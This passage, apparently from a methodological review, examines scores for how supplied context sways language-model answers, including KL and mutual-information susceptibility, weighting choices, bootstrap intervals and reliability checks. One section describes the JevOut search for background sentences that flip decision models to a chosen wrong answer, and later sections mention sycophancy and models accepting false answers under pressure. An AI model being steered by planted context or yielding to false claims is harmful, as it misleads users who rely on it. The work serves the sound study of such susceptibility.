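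For each film, they flagged any position whose score was far from the rest, using a threshold of three times the *median absolute deviation*, the typical distance of the ten scores from their median. They applied the same test to BasicTPS and to the rating the model would print under greedy decoding.

In all four sizes of Qwen 2.5 tested, the distance-based score was significantly lower when the negative review came first or last than when it was in the middle. The effect was strongest in the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters. BasicTPS showed the effect less clearly, and the printed ratings didn't show it at all. The distance-based score also showed the effect in Llama and, less clearly, in Gemma, where the 7B model was an exception.

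This is good evidence that the score can detect a pattern that isn't visible in the printed answers, but not that the pattern is large. The threshold depends on how much a film's ten scores vary. If the typical deviation is 0.001, a score 0.004 below the median gets a flag, though it corresponds to a drop of only 0.04 points in the average rating. The size of the drop would be a better measure of the practical effect than the percentage of films flagged.

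No one appears to have published a direct replication of the film experiments on newer models. The closest later comparison is Zheng and colleagues' study of choices between a more cautious and a less cautious action, which included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Averaged over eight models, the rate of less cautious choices was 43.4 per cent without any account. Accounts of failures lowered it by 24.6 percentage points, and accounts of reliable performance raised it by 25.3. These changes were 57 per cent of the largest possible decrease and 45 per cent of the largest possible increase.

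The models differed widely around these averages. GPT-5.6 Sol moved by 17.0 points after positive accounts, about a third as far as it moved after negative ones. Mistral Small 3.2 moved by 5.0 points after negative accounts and 24.2 after positive ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 moved by about 40 after either kind. So even if the 2024 models were more sensitive to negative text than to positive text, that is not true of all language models.

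## Averaging over contexts and questions

Researchers usually want to make broader claims than a score for one context and one question can support, such as that a model's answer about Austria is easy to change, or that one model follows supplied text more readily than another. These claims rest on averages, whose values depend on the contexts and questions included and the weight given to each.

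### From persuasion to susceptibility

Du and colleagues define the susceptibility score of a query as the average KL persuasion score over contexts:

susceptibility(q) = Σ p(c) × KL score(c, q)

Here p(c) is the weight of context c, and the weights add up to 1. They equate this average with the *mutual information* between context and answer, which measures how much knowing the context helps an observer predict the model's answer.

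The two are equal only if every KL score uses the same reference distribution, the average answer distribution over those contexts. Call this average m:

m(a) = Σ p(c) × p(a | c, q)

For any other reference r, the logarithm in the KL score splits into two parts:

log [p(a | c, q) ÷ r(a)] = log [p(a | c, q) ÷ m(a)] + log [m(a) ÷ r(a)]

Averaged over answers and contexts, the first part gives the mutual information and the second gives the KL divergence of m from r. So if the reference is the prior:

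average KL score = mutual information + KL(m, prior)

The extra term is never negative, and it is zero only when the contexts' effects on the prior average out to nothing. In the invented Austria example, with contexts A, B and C weighted equally, m gives German 0.723, English 0.137, French 0.023 and Tagalog 0.117.

| Context | KL score against the prior (invented) | KL score against the average (invented) |
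|---|---|---|
| A: "Pretend the official language of Austria is Tagalog" | 0.644 | 0.168 |
| B: article on Filipino nurses in Vienna | 0.438 | 0.189 |
| C: implausible claim about Tagalog | 0.039 | 0.225 |
| Average | 0.373 | 0.194 |

The two averages differ by 0.179 nats, which is KL(m, prior). Changing the reference also reverses the ranking of the contexts. Context C hardly moved the answer distribution from the prior, but it scores highest against the average because A and B pulled the average away from German.

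If every context had exactly the same effect as context A, the average against the prior would be 0.644, but the mutual information would be zero, because knowing which context the model received would not help predict its answer. Mutual information therefore doesn't measure how far supplied text moves a model from its original answers, although Du and colleagues' abstract describes susceptibility that way.

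Their formulas require the average over contexts, m, as the reference, and the upper limit they give for the score depends on this. Mutual information equals the entropy of m minus the average entropy of the context-conditional distributions (0.8446 − 0.6504 = 0.1942 in the example), so it can't exceed the entropy of m. The average divergence from the prior can exceed it. If an answer has a prior probability of 0.0001 and every context raises it to 1, that average is 9.2 nats, while the entropy of m is zero.

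Du and colleagues describe susceptibility as the reduction in uncertainty when a context precedes the query, but this reduction is measured from the entropy of m, not from the entropy of the answers to the bare query. In the example, the average entropy with a context is 0.650, higher than the prior's 0.428, even though the mutual information is positive.

The distinction is easy to miss in practice. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) starts a derivation from the mutual information, then replaces the average over contexts with the no-context distribution without adding the extra term. Users of measureLM, the code that accompanies the original paper, should check which reference it computes before calling the output mutual information.

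The average against the prior measures how far supplied text moves the answer. Mutual information measures how much the answer depends on *which* text the model receives, so it leaves out any effect that all the contexts share, such as the effect of having any sentence before the query.

Mutual information also tends to come out too low when the researcher samples few contexts, because the average distribution then fits those particular contexts too closely. With a single context it is always zero. In the Austria example, the three pairs of contexts have an average mutual information of 0.131, against 0.194 for all three together. The average against the prior has no such bias and is 0.373 in both cases. Mutual information should therefore be compared with care across studies that use different numbers of contexts, though the bias shrinks as the number grows.

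### Which contexts fill the average

In the formal definition, the weights come from the language model, so texts to which the model assigns higher probability count for more. Du and colleagues, however, gave equal weight in their experiments to the 600 contexts sampled for each relation. Only 6 of the 600 mention the entity in the query, so 99 per cent of the weight falls on sentences about other entities.

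Suppose, with invented scores, that the 6 relevant sentences score 2 nats each and the other 594 score 0.05 each. The average is:

(6 × 2 + 594 × 0.05) ÷ 600 = 0.07

The irrelevant sentences contribute 71 per cent of this average, although each relevant sentence has 40 times the effect of an irrelevant one. Doubling the effect of the relevant sentences would raise the average by 0.02, while doubling that of the irrelevant ones, from 0.05 to 0.10, would raise it by almost 0.05. A difference in susceptibility between two queries may therefore reflect how the model reacts to irrelevant sentences.

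In the follow-up study by Liu and colleagues, 3.1 per cent of the contexts sampled for each query named the entity, instead of 1 per cent (8 of 256 or 4 of 128, depending on the model). With the same invented scores, the average would be 0.11, about 60 per cent higher, although the model behaves identically.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on the sampled contexts, which may not represent every application. A search assistant, for example, mostly retrieves pages about the subject of the question. If 80 per cent of its contexts were relevant, the invented scores would average 1.61, which is 23 times the figure from the experimental mix. Reporting the averages for relevant and irrelevant contexts separately avoids much of this problem, because readers can then combine them in the proportions that suit their application. The combined result is exact for averages measured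 against the prior but only approximate for mutual information, because the reference for mutual information changes with the weights.

### Averaging over entities

Some contexts should affect every question of a given type. Du and colleagues give the example "Only give wrong answers to questions", and define an *entity-independent persuasion score* for such cases. It keeps the context and the wording of the query fixed and averages over the entities in the query:

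entity-independent persuasion = Σ p(e | c) × KL score(c, q about e)

The weight p(e | c) is the probability that the query concerns entity e, given the context c. As an invented example, suppose the queries ask for the official languages of 100 countries, all with equal weight. If the instruction to give wrong answers scores 1.5 nats for every country, its entity-independent score is also 1.5 nats. If the sentence about Tagalog scores 0.644 nats for Austria and 0.01 for each of the other countries, its average is about 0.016 nats.

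The second result depends heavily on the weights. In the formal definition, a sentence about Austria may make a question about Austria more likely and so raise Austria's weight. If that weight were 0.5 instead of 0.01, the score would be 0.327, about 20 times as high. Equal weights are reasonable for finding contexts that change answers in general, but they make a context that is effective on its own subject look weak.

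Averaging this score over contexts as well gives the *entity-independent susceptibility score*, a single number for a query template such as "What is the official language of {entity}?" With the appropriate weights, it equals the mutual information between context and answer, conditional on the query's entity.

### An estimate that needs no contexts

Running hundreds of contexts for every query is slow. Liu and colleagues needed 10 hours to compute sampled susceptibility scores for 48,800 queries on models with 8 billion parameters. They propose a substitute, *Fisher susceptibility*, which took 20 minutes.

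The method starts from the numbers that represent the query inside the model. If a context changed these numbers by a small amount δ, the KL divergence from the original answer distribution would be approximately:

KL ≈ ½ δᵀJδ

The Fisher information matrix J measures how strongly the answer probabilities respond to small changes in each direction. To remove the contexts from the calculation, Liu and colleagues assume that the changes average to zero, are equally large in every direction and are uncorrelated. The average then depends only on the sum of the diagonal entries of J, which they use as their score.

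Adding a sentence to a prompt isn't obviously a small change, and the authors say they have no theoretical motivation for their assumption about the average and spread of the changes, relying instead on experiments. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the rank correlation between the Fisher score and the sampled score was 0.76 on open queries and 0.47 on closed ones. These correlations may be high enough for picking out queries to study more closely. But the assumption also fixes the mix of contexts, with no way to specify whether they are relevant, so the Fisher score can't measure how susceptibility would change in a different application.

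### When the signs cancel

Targeted persuasion scores can cancel in an average because they can be positive or negative, whereas KL scores are never negative. If one context raises the target's probability by 0.30 on half the questions and lowers it by 0.28 on the other half, its mean score is 0.01, the same as for a context that raises the probability by 0.01 on every question.

Such cancellation can hide large effects in real data. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, accounts of failures and accounts of reliable performance had effects of about 25 percentage points each, in opposite directions, which would average to a rise of 0.4 points. Effects can also cancel between tasks. For Gemma 4 E4B, accounts of failures had an average effect of −0.07 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −8.9 to 10.0. This wide interval suggests that the effect was well above zero on some tasks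 and well below zero on others.

Nguyen and colleagues ran into this problem in an experiment on political texts. Social scientists often ask language models to classify texts, and paste definitions written for human coders into the prompt. The experiment tested whether such definitions bring a model's answers closer to those of experts. It used sentences from British party manifestos, which experts had rated from 1 (extremely left) to 5 (extremely right). The researchers kept sentences that at least three experts had rated and largely agreed on (a standard deviation of at most 0.5), which left 785 sentences on social issues and 3,623 on economic ones.

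Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct rated each sentence with three prompts: a basic one, one that added a detailed technical definition, and one that added five randomly chosen examples of expert ratings. The target was the experts' average rating, rounded to the nearest whole number. A positive distance-based score means the addition brought the model's rating closer to the target.

| Added context | Sentences | Mean score | Reported variance | Standard error of the mean |
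|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical definition | Social | 0.011 | 0.095 | 0.011 |
| Technical definition | Economic | 0.016 | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| Five examples | Social | 0.062 | 0.175 | 0.015 |
| Five examples | Economic | −0.072 | 0.124 | 0.006 |

The standard errors are calculated from the reported variances and the numbers of sentences. On average, the definitions hardly helped, and the five examples moved the model away from the experts on economic sentences. But the variances are large. For social sentences with the definition, the variance of 0.095 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.31. If the score divides distances by the four steps of the scale, this standard deviation is more than one step, while the mean is 0.04 of a step. The definition seems to have changed many individual ratings, some towards the experts and some away.

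These figures are inconsistent. Nguyen and colleagues report that all four means differ from zero, with p-values near zero, but the first mean is no larger than its standard error, so its p-value should not be near zero. If the reported variances were standard deviations, that mean would be about three standard errors from zero, but the typical movement would be 0.4 of a step instead of 1.2. The conclusion points the same way in either case, because the spread is still much larger than the mean.

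Agreement with the experts on social sentences did improve by another measure, the root-mean-square error, which fell from 0.99 to 0.88. This measure squares each error before averaging, so large errors count more, and it can fall even when the mean score is near zero. Suppose the model is two steps wrong on one sentence and exactly right on another, and adding the definition makes it one step wrong on both. The average distance from the experts is still one step, so the mean score is zero, but the root-mean-square error falls from 1.41 to 1.

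Different patterns of movement can produce the same mean and variance. A mean near zero and a variance of 0.095 could arise if most sentences moved by a moderate amount, or if 1 sentence in 10 moved the whole length of the scale and the rest did not move. The mean absolute change would be about 0.25 in the first case, if the scores followed a bell curve, and about 0.10 in the second, where 90 per cent of the sentences would count as unmoved. A researcher should therefore also report the mean absolute change and the shares of questions that moved towards the target and away from it, counting only movements above a size fixed in advance.

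### The average context and the worst one

An average over contexts is suitable when nobody is choosing contexts to mislead the system. If someone can choose them, the most damaging context matters more, and its score may be far above the average. In the invented set of 600 sentences, the average score was 0.07 nats and the highest was 2 nats.

In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of effect in decision models, which return a probability for each option on a fixed list instead of writing a reply. They tested Jev, a commercial decision model, and three other systems on 700 items from seven datasets. For each system, they kept the items it initially answered correctly and chose the wrong option it rated most probable as the target. Another language model then wrote background sentences to add to each item, and a separate check rejected sentences that fitted badly,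 changed the correct answer or told the system what to choose.

Their *targeted flip rate* takes the worst context for each item first and averages over items afterwards. An item counts as flipped if any accepted context made the system choose the target:

targeted flip rate = items flipped by at least one context ÷ items initially answered correctly

A single sentence, written without knowledge of the target, flipped 2.2 per cent of Jev's 508 correct decisions. A search of up to 64 accepted contexts per item flipped 61.4 per cent. For example, a sentence about consequences for future generations moved Jev from the correct definition in a climate-ethics question, at 0.97, to the target, at 0.54. For the other systems, the flip rates were 6.4 to 8.4 per cent with one neutral sentence and 64.9 to 73.2 per cent after the search.

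Part of the rise reflects the number of attempts. One sentence written with knowledge of the target flipped 16.9 per cent of Jev's decisions, and repeated independent attempts of this kind, up to the same limit of 64, flipped 48.0 per cent. The full search, which refined sentences that had already moved probability towards the target, added 13.4 points. If every decision had the same 16.9 per cent chance of flipping at each attempt, 64 independent attempts would have flipped almost all of them. Some decisions must therefore be much easier to flip than others, although repetitive sentences could also explain part of the shortfall.

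A worst-case rate can only rise as the search continues, so it can't be interpreted without knowing how many contexts were tried. The true rate may also be higher, because a better search might find contexts that this one missed. However, some of the flips may be justified. Three people judged a sample of 250 successful contexts, and for 91.6 per cent of the contexts, most of the judges agreed that the text was natural, compatible with the correct answer and free of evidence that would decide the question differently.

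### Pooling questions or topics

Averaging over questions also requires choosing weights. A *pooled* average counts every question equally, so topics with more questions have more influence. The alternative is to average within each topic first and then weight the topics equally, as Zheng and colleagues did with tasks. Xu and colleagues report flip rates for each dataset, which allows a comparison. OpenSourceJev is an open imitation of Jev, Von is a small decision model, and plain Qwen is an ordinary language model that scores numbered options.

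| System | Items initially correct, out of 700 | Pooled flip rate | Flip rate with equal weight per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 508 | 61.4% | 62.6% |
| OpenSourceJev | 328 | 72.6% | 69.9% |
| Von | 328 | 73.2% | 77.2% |
| Plain Qwen | 285 | 64.9% | 60.1% |

Jev has the lowest flip rate in the pooled column, while plain Qwen has the lowest in the equally weighted column. The main reason is a dataset of questions with several correct answers, which supplied 82 of plain Qwen's 285 items and had a flip rate of 89.0 per cent. Pooling gives that dataset more than a quarter of the weight, compared with a seventh under equal weighting. The pooled difference between Jev and plain Qwen is 3.5 points with a standard error of about 3.6, so neither column is good evidence that one is harder to redirect than the other.

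Equal weighting counts noisy estimates from small topics as much as estimates from large ones. Von's rate of 100 per cent on one dataset comes from 16 items, with a 95 per cent interval of about 81 to 100, yet it makes up a seventh of Von's average. Pooling suits claims about a particular collection of questions, or about a collection whose mix of topics matches actual use. For claims about topics in general, equal weighting is better, provided that each topic has enough questions.

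An average can also be far from every value it combines. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, Liu and colleagues report a mean susceptibility of 0.66 on open queries, which combines 0.27 for queries phrased as questions with 1.05 for unfinished sentences. Their overall score for Llama 2 7B Chat appears to be wrong. It is 0.57, but the midpoint between the model's open and closed averages (0.61 and 0.23) is 0.42. For the other 13 of their 14 models, the overall score is within 0.03 of this midpoint. The corresponding base model, which was not trained to follow instructions, has an overall score of 0.34. Going by the printed scores, this training raised susceptibility by 0.23, but weighting the two query types equally gives a rise of about 0.09.

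### Questions the model first got wrong

Keeping only the questions that a model answered correctly means that different models are tested on different sets of questions. In the study by Xu and colleagues, this filter left 83 of 100 MMLU-Pro questions for Jev and 18 for Von.

Averaging only over the questions each model answers correctly can make a more knowledgeable model look easier to sway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models both answer the same 60 easy questions correctly, and a set of contexts flips 6 of those answers in each. Only one model also answers 30 hard questions correctly, though less confidently, and the contexts flip 18 of those answers. Its flip rate is 24 out of 90, or 27 per cent, against 10 per cent for the other model, even though the two have the same flip rate on the easy questions.

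Comparing models only on questions that all of them answered correctly removes this difference. Xu and colleagues used a similar matching rule when they tested whether contexts found for one model also changed another's answers. But the shared set will contain mostly easy questions and shrinks with every model added, so researchers should report its size with the result. A score based on the change in a target's probability doesn't require a correct starting answer, so researchers can keep every question and report separate results for those the model initially got right and wrong.

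### Intervals for the averages

A study with 50 questions and 600 contexts per question has 30,000 scores, but it doesn't have 30,000 independent observations. Scores for the same question tend to be alike. If there are n questions with k contexts each, the standard error of the overall mean is approximately:

√(B² ÷ n + W² ÷ nk)

B is the standard deviation between questions' true averages, and W is the standard deviation between contexts within a question. With invented values of 0.20 for B and 0.30 for W, the standard error is 0.028. Treating all 30,000 scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.002 and make the interval almost 14 times too narrow. Adding contexts barely reduces the standard error, because the first term depends only on the number of questions.

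The *bootstrap* estimates this uncertainty by resampling the data. To respect the grouping, the researcher should resample whole questions:

1. Fix the weights of contexts and topics, and compute the average as it will appear in the report.
2. Within each topic, draw as many questions as the topic contains, with replacement. Some questions will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. For every question drawn, take all of its contexts, wordings and answer orders together.
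4. Recompute the reported average from this new set, with the same weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval.

To compare two models or two kinds of context, the researcher draws the same questions for both in each resample and records the difference. Xu and colleagues did this with 5,000 resamples, grouped by dataset, to test whether access to probabilities helps a search for damaging contexts. On 140 of Jev's decisions, a search that refined contexts using the target's probability had a flip rate 7.1 points higher than one that used only whether the answer had flipped, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. For a single flip rate with one yes-or-no result per question, they used the Wilson interval, a standard formula that needs no resampling.

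Questions may come in groups. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, the 100 entities of a relation share the same 600 contexts and the same query templates. If a claim is meant to hold for new relations, the researcher should resample the 122 relations, keeping each relation's entities together.

Resampling questions also leaves the contexts fixed, so the interval covers new questions but not new contexts. In the manifesto experiment, the five examples appear to have been a single random selection. The small standard error for economic sentences shows that those five examples moved the model away from the experts across many sentences, but a different five might have moved it closer. To measure that uncertainty, researchers would need to test several sets of examples on the same sentences.

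## Testing whether the scores are reliable and valid

A score is *reliable* if it stays about the same under changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new sample of contexts from the same source or a reworded question. It has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other measures of the same thing. A useful score needs both. For example, a context's word count is perfectly reliable, since every recount gives the same result, but it is a poor measure of how far the context moves an answer.

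Du and colleagues tested whether their persuasion and susceptibility scores are reliable and valid, then used them to study which contexts are persuasive and which answers are easy to sway.

### The experiment

The full design had 122 relations, each with 100 entities (half of them invented), 600 contexts and four wordings of the query. Running every combination takes about 29 million prompts per model, which helps explain why Du and colleagues relied on next-token probabilities.

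They used six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models from 2023 with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia suits this work because all sizes were trained on the same public collection of text, the Pile, so researchers can count how often a fact appears in it. However, these models were not trained to follow instructions, so the results may not hold for current assistants. Several of the main results also come only from the model with 6.9 billion parameters.

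### Do high scores go with changed answers?

To test the persuasion score, Du and colleagues had the 6.9-billion-parameter model write an answer to each query after each context. They used string matching to classify each answer as the model's original answer, the context's answer or something else. If the score measures persuasion, contexts that led the model to give the context's answer should score higher than contexts that left the original answer in place.

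They checked this separately for each of the 122 topics with a permutation test, which shuffled the labels 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled data had a difference as large as the real one. They also corrected for running so many tests. The successful contexts had significantly higher scores in 59 per cent of topics for open queries, but only 34 per cent for closed ones.

These are percentages of topics, so they don't show how well a context's score predicts whether the answer will change. A topic can also miss significance because too few contexts changed the answer for the test to detect a difference. Even so, 59 per cent is lower than one might expect, because the score and the written answer come from the same model and largely from the same probabilities, so some agreement is almost guaranteed.

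Du and colleagues call the result for closed queries surprising and suggest two causes. The model may associate certain words with "Yes" or "No" whatever the sentence means, and a closed query already mentions a possible answer as well as the entity. In an appendix, they add that the original answer to every closed query was "Yes", so a context might have made the model more confident in "Yes".

That would weaken the link between scores and changed answers. Suppose, for example, that a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 when asked whether German is the official language of Austria.

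| Context | Probability of "Yes" with the context (invented) | Does the answer change? | KL score against the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the model more confident | 0.90 | No | 0.226 |
| Contradicts the model | 0.45 | Yes | 0.046 |

The context that changes the answer scores about a fifth as high as the one that doesn't. The KL score ignores direction, so with only two possible answers it can easily rank a context that confirms the model's answer above one that changes it. A closed test should therefore include questions whose correct answer is "No", and researchers should report BasicTPS towards the context's answer alongside the KL score.

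### A loose relation to the memorization ratio

To test the susceptibility score, Du and colleagues compared it with the memorization ratio. They calculated this ratio for each query about an entity by varying only the context. Susceptible answers should have low ratios, because the model often changes them in response to context.

The highest susceptibility score fell as the ratio rose, but answers with a low ratio could have high or low scores, so they did not find a simple correlation. They explain the wide range at low ratios by the model's initial confidence, since overturning a confident answer changes the distribution more than overturning a near-tie.

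This explanation is reasonable, but a falling maximum is weak evidence by itself. The highest of 1,000 scores will usually exceed the highest of 20 drawn from the same distribution, so the maximum can fall just because fewer answers have high ratios. Quartiles are more informative because they don't depend on sample size in this way. For open queries, the quartiles of susceptibility mostly fell as the memorization ratio rose, except in the group with the lowest ratios. For closed queries, they mostly rose, which is the opposite of what convergent validity requires.

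The researchers suggest that the lowest group of open queries includes entities whose answers the model didn't know. The memorization ratio can't distinguish a model that follows the context despite knowing an answer from one that had no answer to begin with, but susceptibility might. This could be an advantage of susceptibility, but it also means that disagreement between the two measures is little evidence against it. A stronger test would be to predict where the measures should disagree, and why, before comparing them.

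### New samples and new wordings

Du and colleagues tested reliability by repeating the measurement with three random samples of contexts and by comparing the two wordings of each open and closed query. The scores varied very little between samples. They also varied little between the two closed wordings, such as "Is Slovenia's capital Ljubljana?" and "Is Ljubljana the capital of Slovenia?", but they varied a lot between the two open wordings.

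Agreement between samples is an easier test to pass than it sounds. For persuasion scores, the researchers kept only contexts that appeared in every sample. A context's score on a given query can then change only if the reference distribution changes, so it can't change at all if the reference is the prior. The comparison does test susceptibility scores, but each one is an average over 600 contexts from the same templates, so sampling error should be small. The result doesn't show that web pages or arguments would give similar scores.

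A low variance is also not enough to establish reliability. Closed queries had scores roughly an order of magnitude smaller than open ones, and small scores have small variances even when they are unreliable. What matters is whether rewording changes a score by less than the scores differ from each other:

reliability = B² ÷ (B² + W²)

Here B is the standard deviation of the true scores across queries, and W is the standard deviation that rewording causes within a query. Suppose W is 0.01 nats, so the variance from rewording is 0.0001. If B is 0.10, the reliability is 0.99, and the score ranks queries dependably. If B is also 0.01, the reliability is 0.50, so half the variance in scores comes from wording.

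Du and colleagues attribute the variation between open wordings to unfinished sentences, which allow a wider range of continuations. The variation is still a problem because readers want the score to show how context affects the model's answer about, say, the capital of Slovenia, however the query is worded. The follow-up by Liu, Du and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Open-query scores are therefore comparable only when the wording is the same.

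### What made contexts persuasive and answers susceptible

| Comparison | Share of topics with a significant difference, open queries | Closed queries | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant contexts score higher than irrelevant ones | 95–100% | 83–100% | All six |
| Negated contexts score differently from plain ones | 74% | 88% | 6.9 billion parameters |
| Invented entities are more susceptible than real ones | 60% (73 of 122) | 50% (61 of 122) | 6.9 billion parameters |

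The finding on relevance has the best support. It held in all six models, and the difference grew with model size. But the design can't show whether a model understood the claim or gave more weight to a sentence because it repeated a name from the question.

Emphasis mostly affected closed queries, and its effect was largest in the models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Du and colleagues suggest that smaller models are worse at using context and that larger ones have firmer prior knowledge. They also suggest that the models may associate "definitely" with "Yes", and the design gives some reason to prefer this explanation. If the comparison used all the contexts, as the description suggests, 198 of the 200 emphatic sentences for each entity were about other entities. If "definitely" in a sentence about Portugal changes an answer about Austria, it does so without making a claim about Austria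 more convincing.

In most topics, negated sentences scored differently from the plain versions, but not consistently higher or lower. This may be because denying an answer matters only if the model considered it likely. The smallest model reacted most strongly, and on closed queries the word "not" may have prompted it to answer "No".

Comparing real and invented entities tests whether prior knowledge makes a model's answers less susceptible to context. Official languages showed one of the clearest effects. On open queries, answers about real places were less susceptible than answers about invented ones. Across all topics, the difference was significant in 60 per cent of cases with open queries and half of those with closed queries. Du and colleagues suspect that in the other topics the model knew little about the real entities either. They removed invented names that occurred in the training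 data, but the remaining names could still differ from real ones in length, spelling or style.

Counting how often a fact appears in the training data avoids this sharp division. The researchers searched about a third of the Pile for cases where an entity and its answer occurred within 50 words of each other. More frequent pairs tended to have lower susceptibility scores. The *Spearman correlation*, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.23. Squaring it gives 0.05, so frequency accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in susceptibility ranks. The general tendency is weak, and frequency would be a poor basis for predicting the model's susceptibility for a particular country.

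The correlation also mixes topics. Each entity's score was averaged over the queries that applied to it, and the relation between frequency and susceptibility differed a lot between topics. In a separate analysis, the gap between real and invented entities tended to be larger in topics where the real entities were more frequent. This second correlation was also −0.23, but significant only for open queries.

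The highest susceptibility scores also fell as an entity's number of links in the YAGO database rose. This measure is harder to interpret because it counts links of the same kind as the query. A question about who studied at a university with hundreds of listed graduates has hundreds of correct answers, so the count reflects the range of possible answers as well as the model's familiarity with the university.

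The advantage of real entities generally grew with model size and was absent in the smallest model. Since all six models learned from the same text, differences in training data can't explain the trend. The trend is less certain in other model families. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, pressed models to accept false answers to questions they had first answered correctly. On 78 questions that three sizes of Qwen 3.5 all answered correctly at first, the share of false answers accepted fell by 12.8 percentage points from 2 to 4 billion parameters, and by another 32.1 points at 9 billion. But Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters both accepted false answers to about 96 per cent of the questions they had first answered correctly.

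### Friends, enemies and first names

Du and colleagues also applied the susceptibility score to two practical problems. The first was labelling relationships in text, where a model's existing knowledge of the people may affect the label. They listed well-known pairs of friends, such as Frodo Baggins and Samwise Gamgee, and of enemies, such as David and Goliath. They then added sentences stating that one loved or hated the other. Answers about enemies were less susceptible than answers about friends, so a model's labels for friends might depend more on the text.

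The two lists differ in other ways, however. All 25 pairs of friends are individual people or characters, while the 48 pairs of enemies include football clubs, companies and countries. A model's answers about Visa and Mastercard may be harder to sway than its answers about Frodo and Sam because Visa and Mastercard are companies, or because of how often the names in each pair appear together. Du and colleagues do not identify the cause of the difference between the lists.

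The second case concerned gender stereotypes. GPT-4 generated 20 stereotypical sentences about men, 20 about women, 20 names of each gender and 20 neutral queries, such as what a named person is good at. The researchers also made gender-swapped versions of the sentences. Susceptibility scores for masculine names were highest after sentences that applied feminine stereotypes to men and lowest after sentences that applied masculine ones. Scores for feminine names were about the same whether the sentences applied feminine or masculine stereotypes to women.

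The scores don't establish the researchers' suggestion that masculine stereotypes are better represented in the training data. They measure how much the answer depends on which sentence came first, not whether it moved towards a stereotype or away from it. The differences are also small, with averages roughly between 0.18 and 0.24 nats. The p-values are below one in a million, but the scores come from only 20 names per gender, and a test that treats scores for the same name as independent will overstate the evidence. The training data, the Pile, is public, so counting the stereotypes in it would test the explanation better.

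### Validity checks that a score could fail

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar check on BasicTPS. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct their 500 queries about official languages, each preceded by a false statement, and recorded the model's most likely answer to each. The target answer was the language named in the false statement. Scores were generally higher when the model gave the target answer than when it kept its original answer or gave a third one.

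They rightly call this a sanity check. If a context turns an unlikely answer into the most likely one, the probability of that answer has almost certainly risen, and BasicTPS is the size of that rise. A failure would have pointed to a programming error, but passing adds little evidence that the score measures anything beyond its own definition. They report no significance test for the difference. Sampling full written replies and grouping them by meaning would be a more independent comparison.

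A low correlation between two measures is ambiguous too, because it can mean that they measure different things or that one of them is noisy. Dementaviciute and colleagues addressed this in their comparison of nine tests of how persuasive models are. They estimated each test's *split-half reliability*, the agreement between results from two halves of its items, and used it to correct the correlation between tests:

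corrected correlation = ρ ÷ √(r₁ × r₂)

Here ρ is the Spearman correlation between two tests' rankings of the models, and r₁ and r₂ are the tests' reliabilities. Eight of the nine tests had a reliability of at least 0.80, but the average correlation between them was only 0.25. With both reliabilities at 0.80, the correction raises 0.25 to 0.31, far below the 0.7 the researchers use as a reference for two measures of the same thing, so noise is unlikely to explain why the tests disagree. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two of the nine tests and last on another.

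That study rates models as persuaders, but its method also applies to susceptibility. Scores on most of its tests based on honest argument correlated with the models' general capability, so the tests could agree even if none measured persuasion well. Two susceptibility scores could likewise agree because both are high for models with many near-tied answers.

Another approach is to create a difference between two models and check whether their scores differ as expected. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating how much a chatbot flatters and agrees with its users, was tested on two chatbots, one set up to be more sycophantic than the other. The more sycophantic one scored higher overall and on all three parts of the scale. A researcher could do the same for susceptibility by telling one copy of a model to rely on the supplied text and another to ignore it. If the first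 copy doesn't score higher, either the score is flawed or the instructions had no effect.

### Twelve ways to contradict a model

Du and colleagues reworded their queries, but all their contexts came from three types of template. Dutta and colleagues show how much the wording of the *context* can matter. Two of the researchers each wrote six messages suggesting a false answer and fixed the wording before seeing any model's responses. The team compared these twelve messages with a standard one: "That answer is incorrect. The correct answer is…", followed by the false answer and a request to answer again.

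They used 100 factual questions and three models, keeping only the questions that a model answered correctly in two different wordings. They then counted how often the model adopted the false answer. The table gives the differences from the standard message in percentage points.

| Model | Questions kept | Average difference | Standard deviation across messages | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 36 | −13.2 | 10.1 | −22.2 to +8.3 |
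| Llama 3.2 3B | 37 | −22.3 | 8.1 | −35.1 to −8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 23 | −29.0 | 13.0 | −43.5 to −4.3 |

On average, the new messages persuaded every model less often than the standard message did. For Llama and DeepSeek, this was true of all twelve new messages. Each author's messages showed the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend on one person's style. The p-values were 0.0034 for Qwen and 0.00049 for Llama and DeepSeek. If the test flips the signs of the twelve differences, 0.00049 is the lowest p-value it can give.

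Using only the standard message would also have made DeepSeek look easier to sway, relative to Qwen, than it does when the rates are averaged over all twelve messages. Switching to the average lowers DeepSeek's rate by about 16 points more than Qwen's, so subtracting the same amount from every model's rate can't correct the distortion.

The estimates for individual messages are less certain. Qwen's range corresponds to between 8 fewer and 3 more false answers out of 36. With 23 to 37 questions, the rate for a single message has a standard error of up to 8 to 10 points, so part of the spread between messages may come from which questions qualified. In a separate statistical model that allowed for differences between questions, the standard deviation between messages was 1.0 to 1.5 on the log-odds scale. An increase of 1.3 on that scale would raise the chance of accepting the false answer from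 50 to 79 per cent. Dutta and colleagues warn that these estimates depend on their assumptions and on only twelve messages from two authors.

Some of the differences reflect the content of the messages rather than a failure of reliability. One message began "I might be misremembering", while another cited "the official source". If a model gives more weight to an official source than to a doubtful memory, a good score should reflect that. The closest to a pure rewording was "No, that's not right. The correct answer is…", which differs from the standard message mainly in omitting the request to answer again. The study supports the claim that susceptibility depends on how someone presents a false answer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of phrasing alone.

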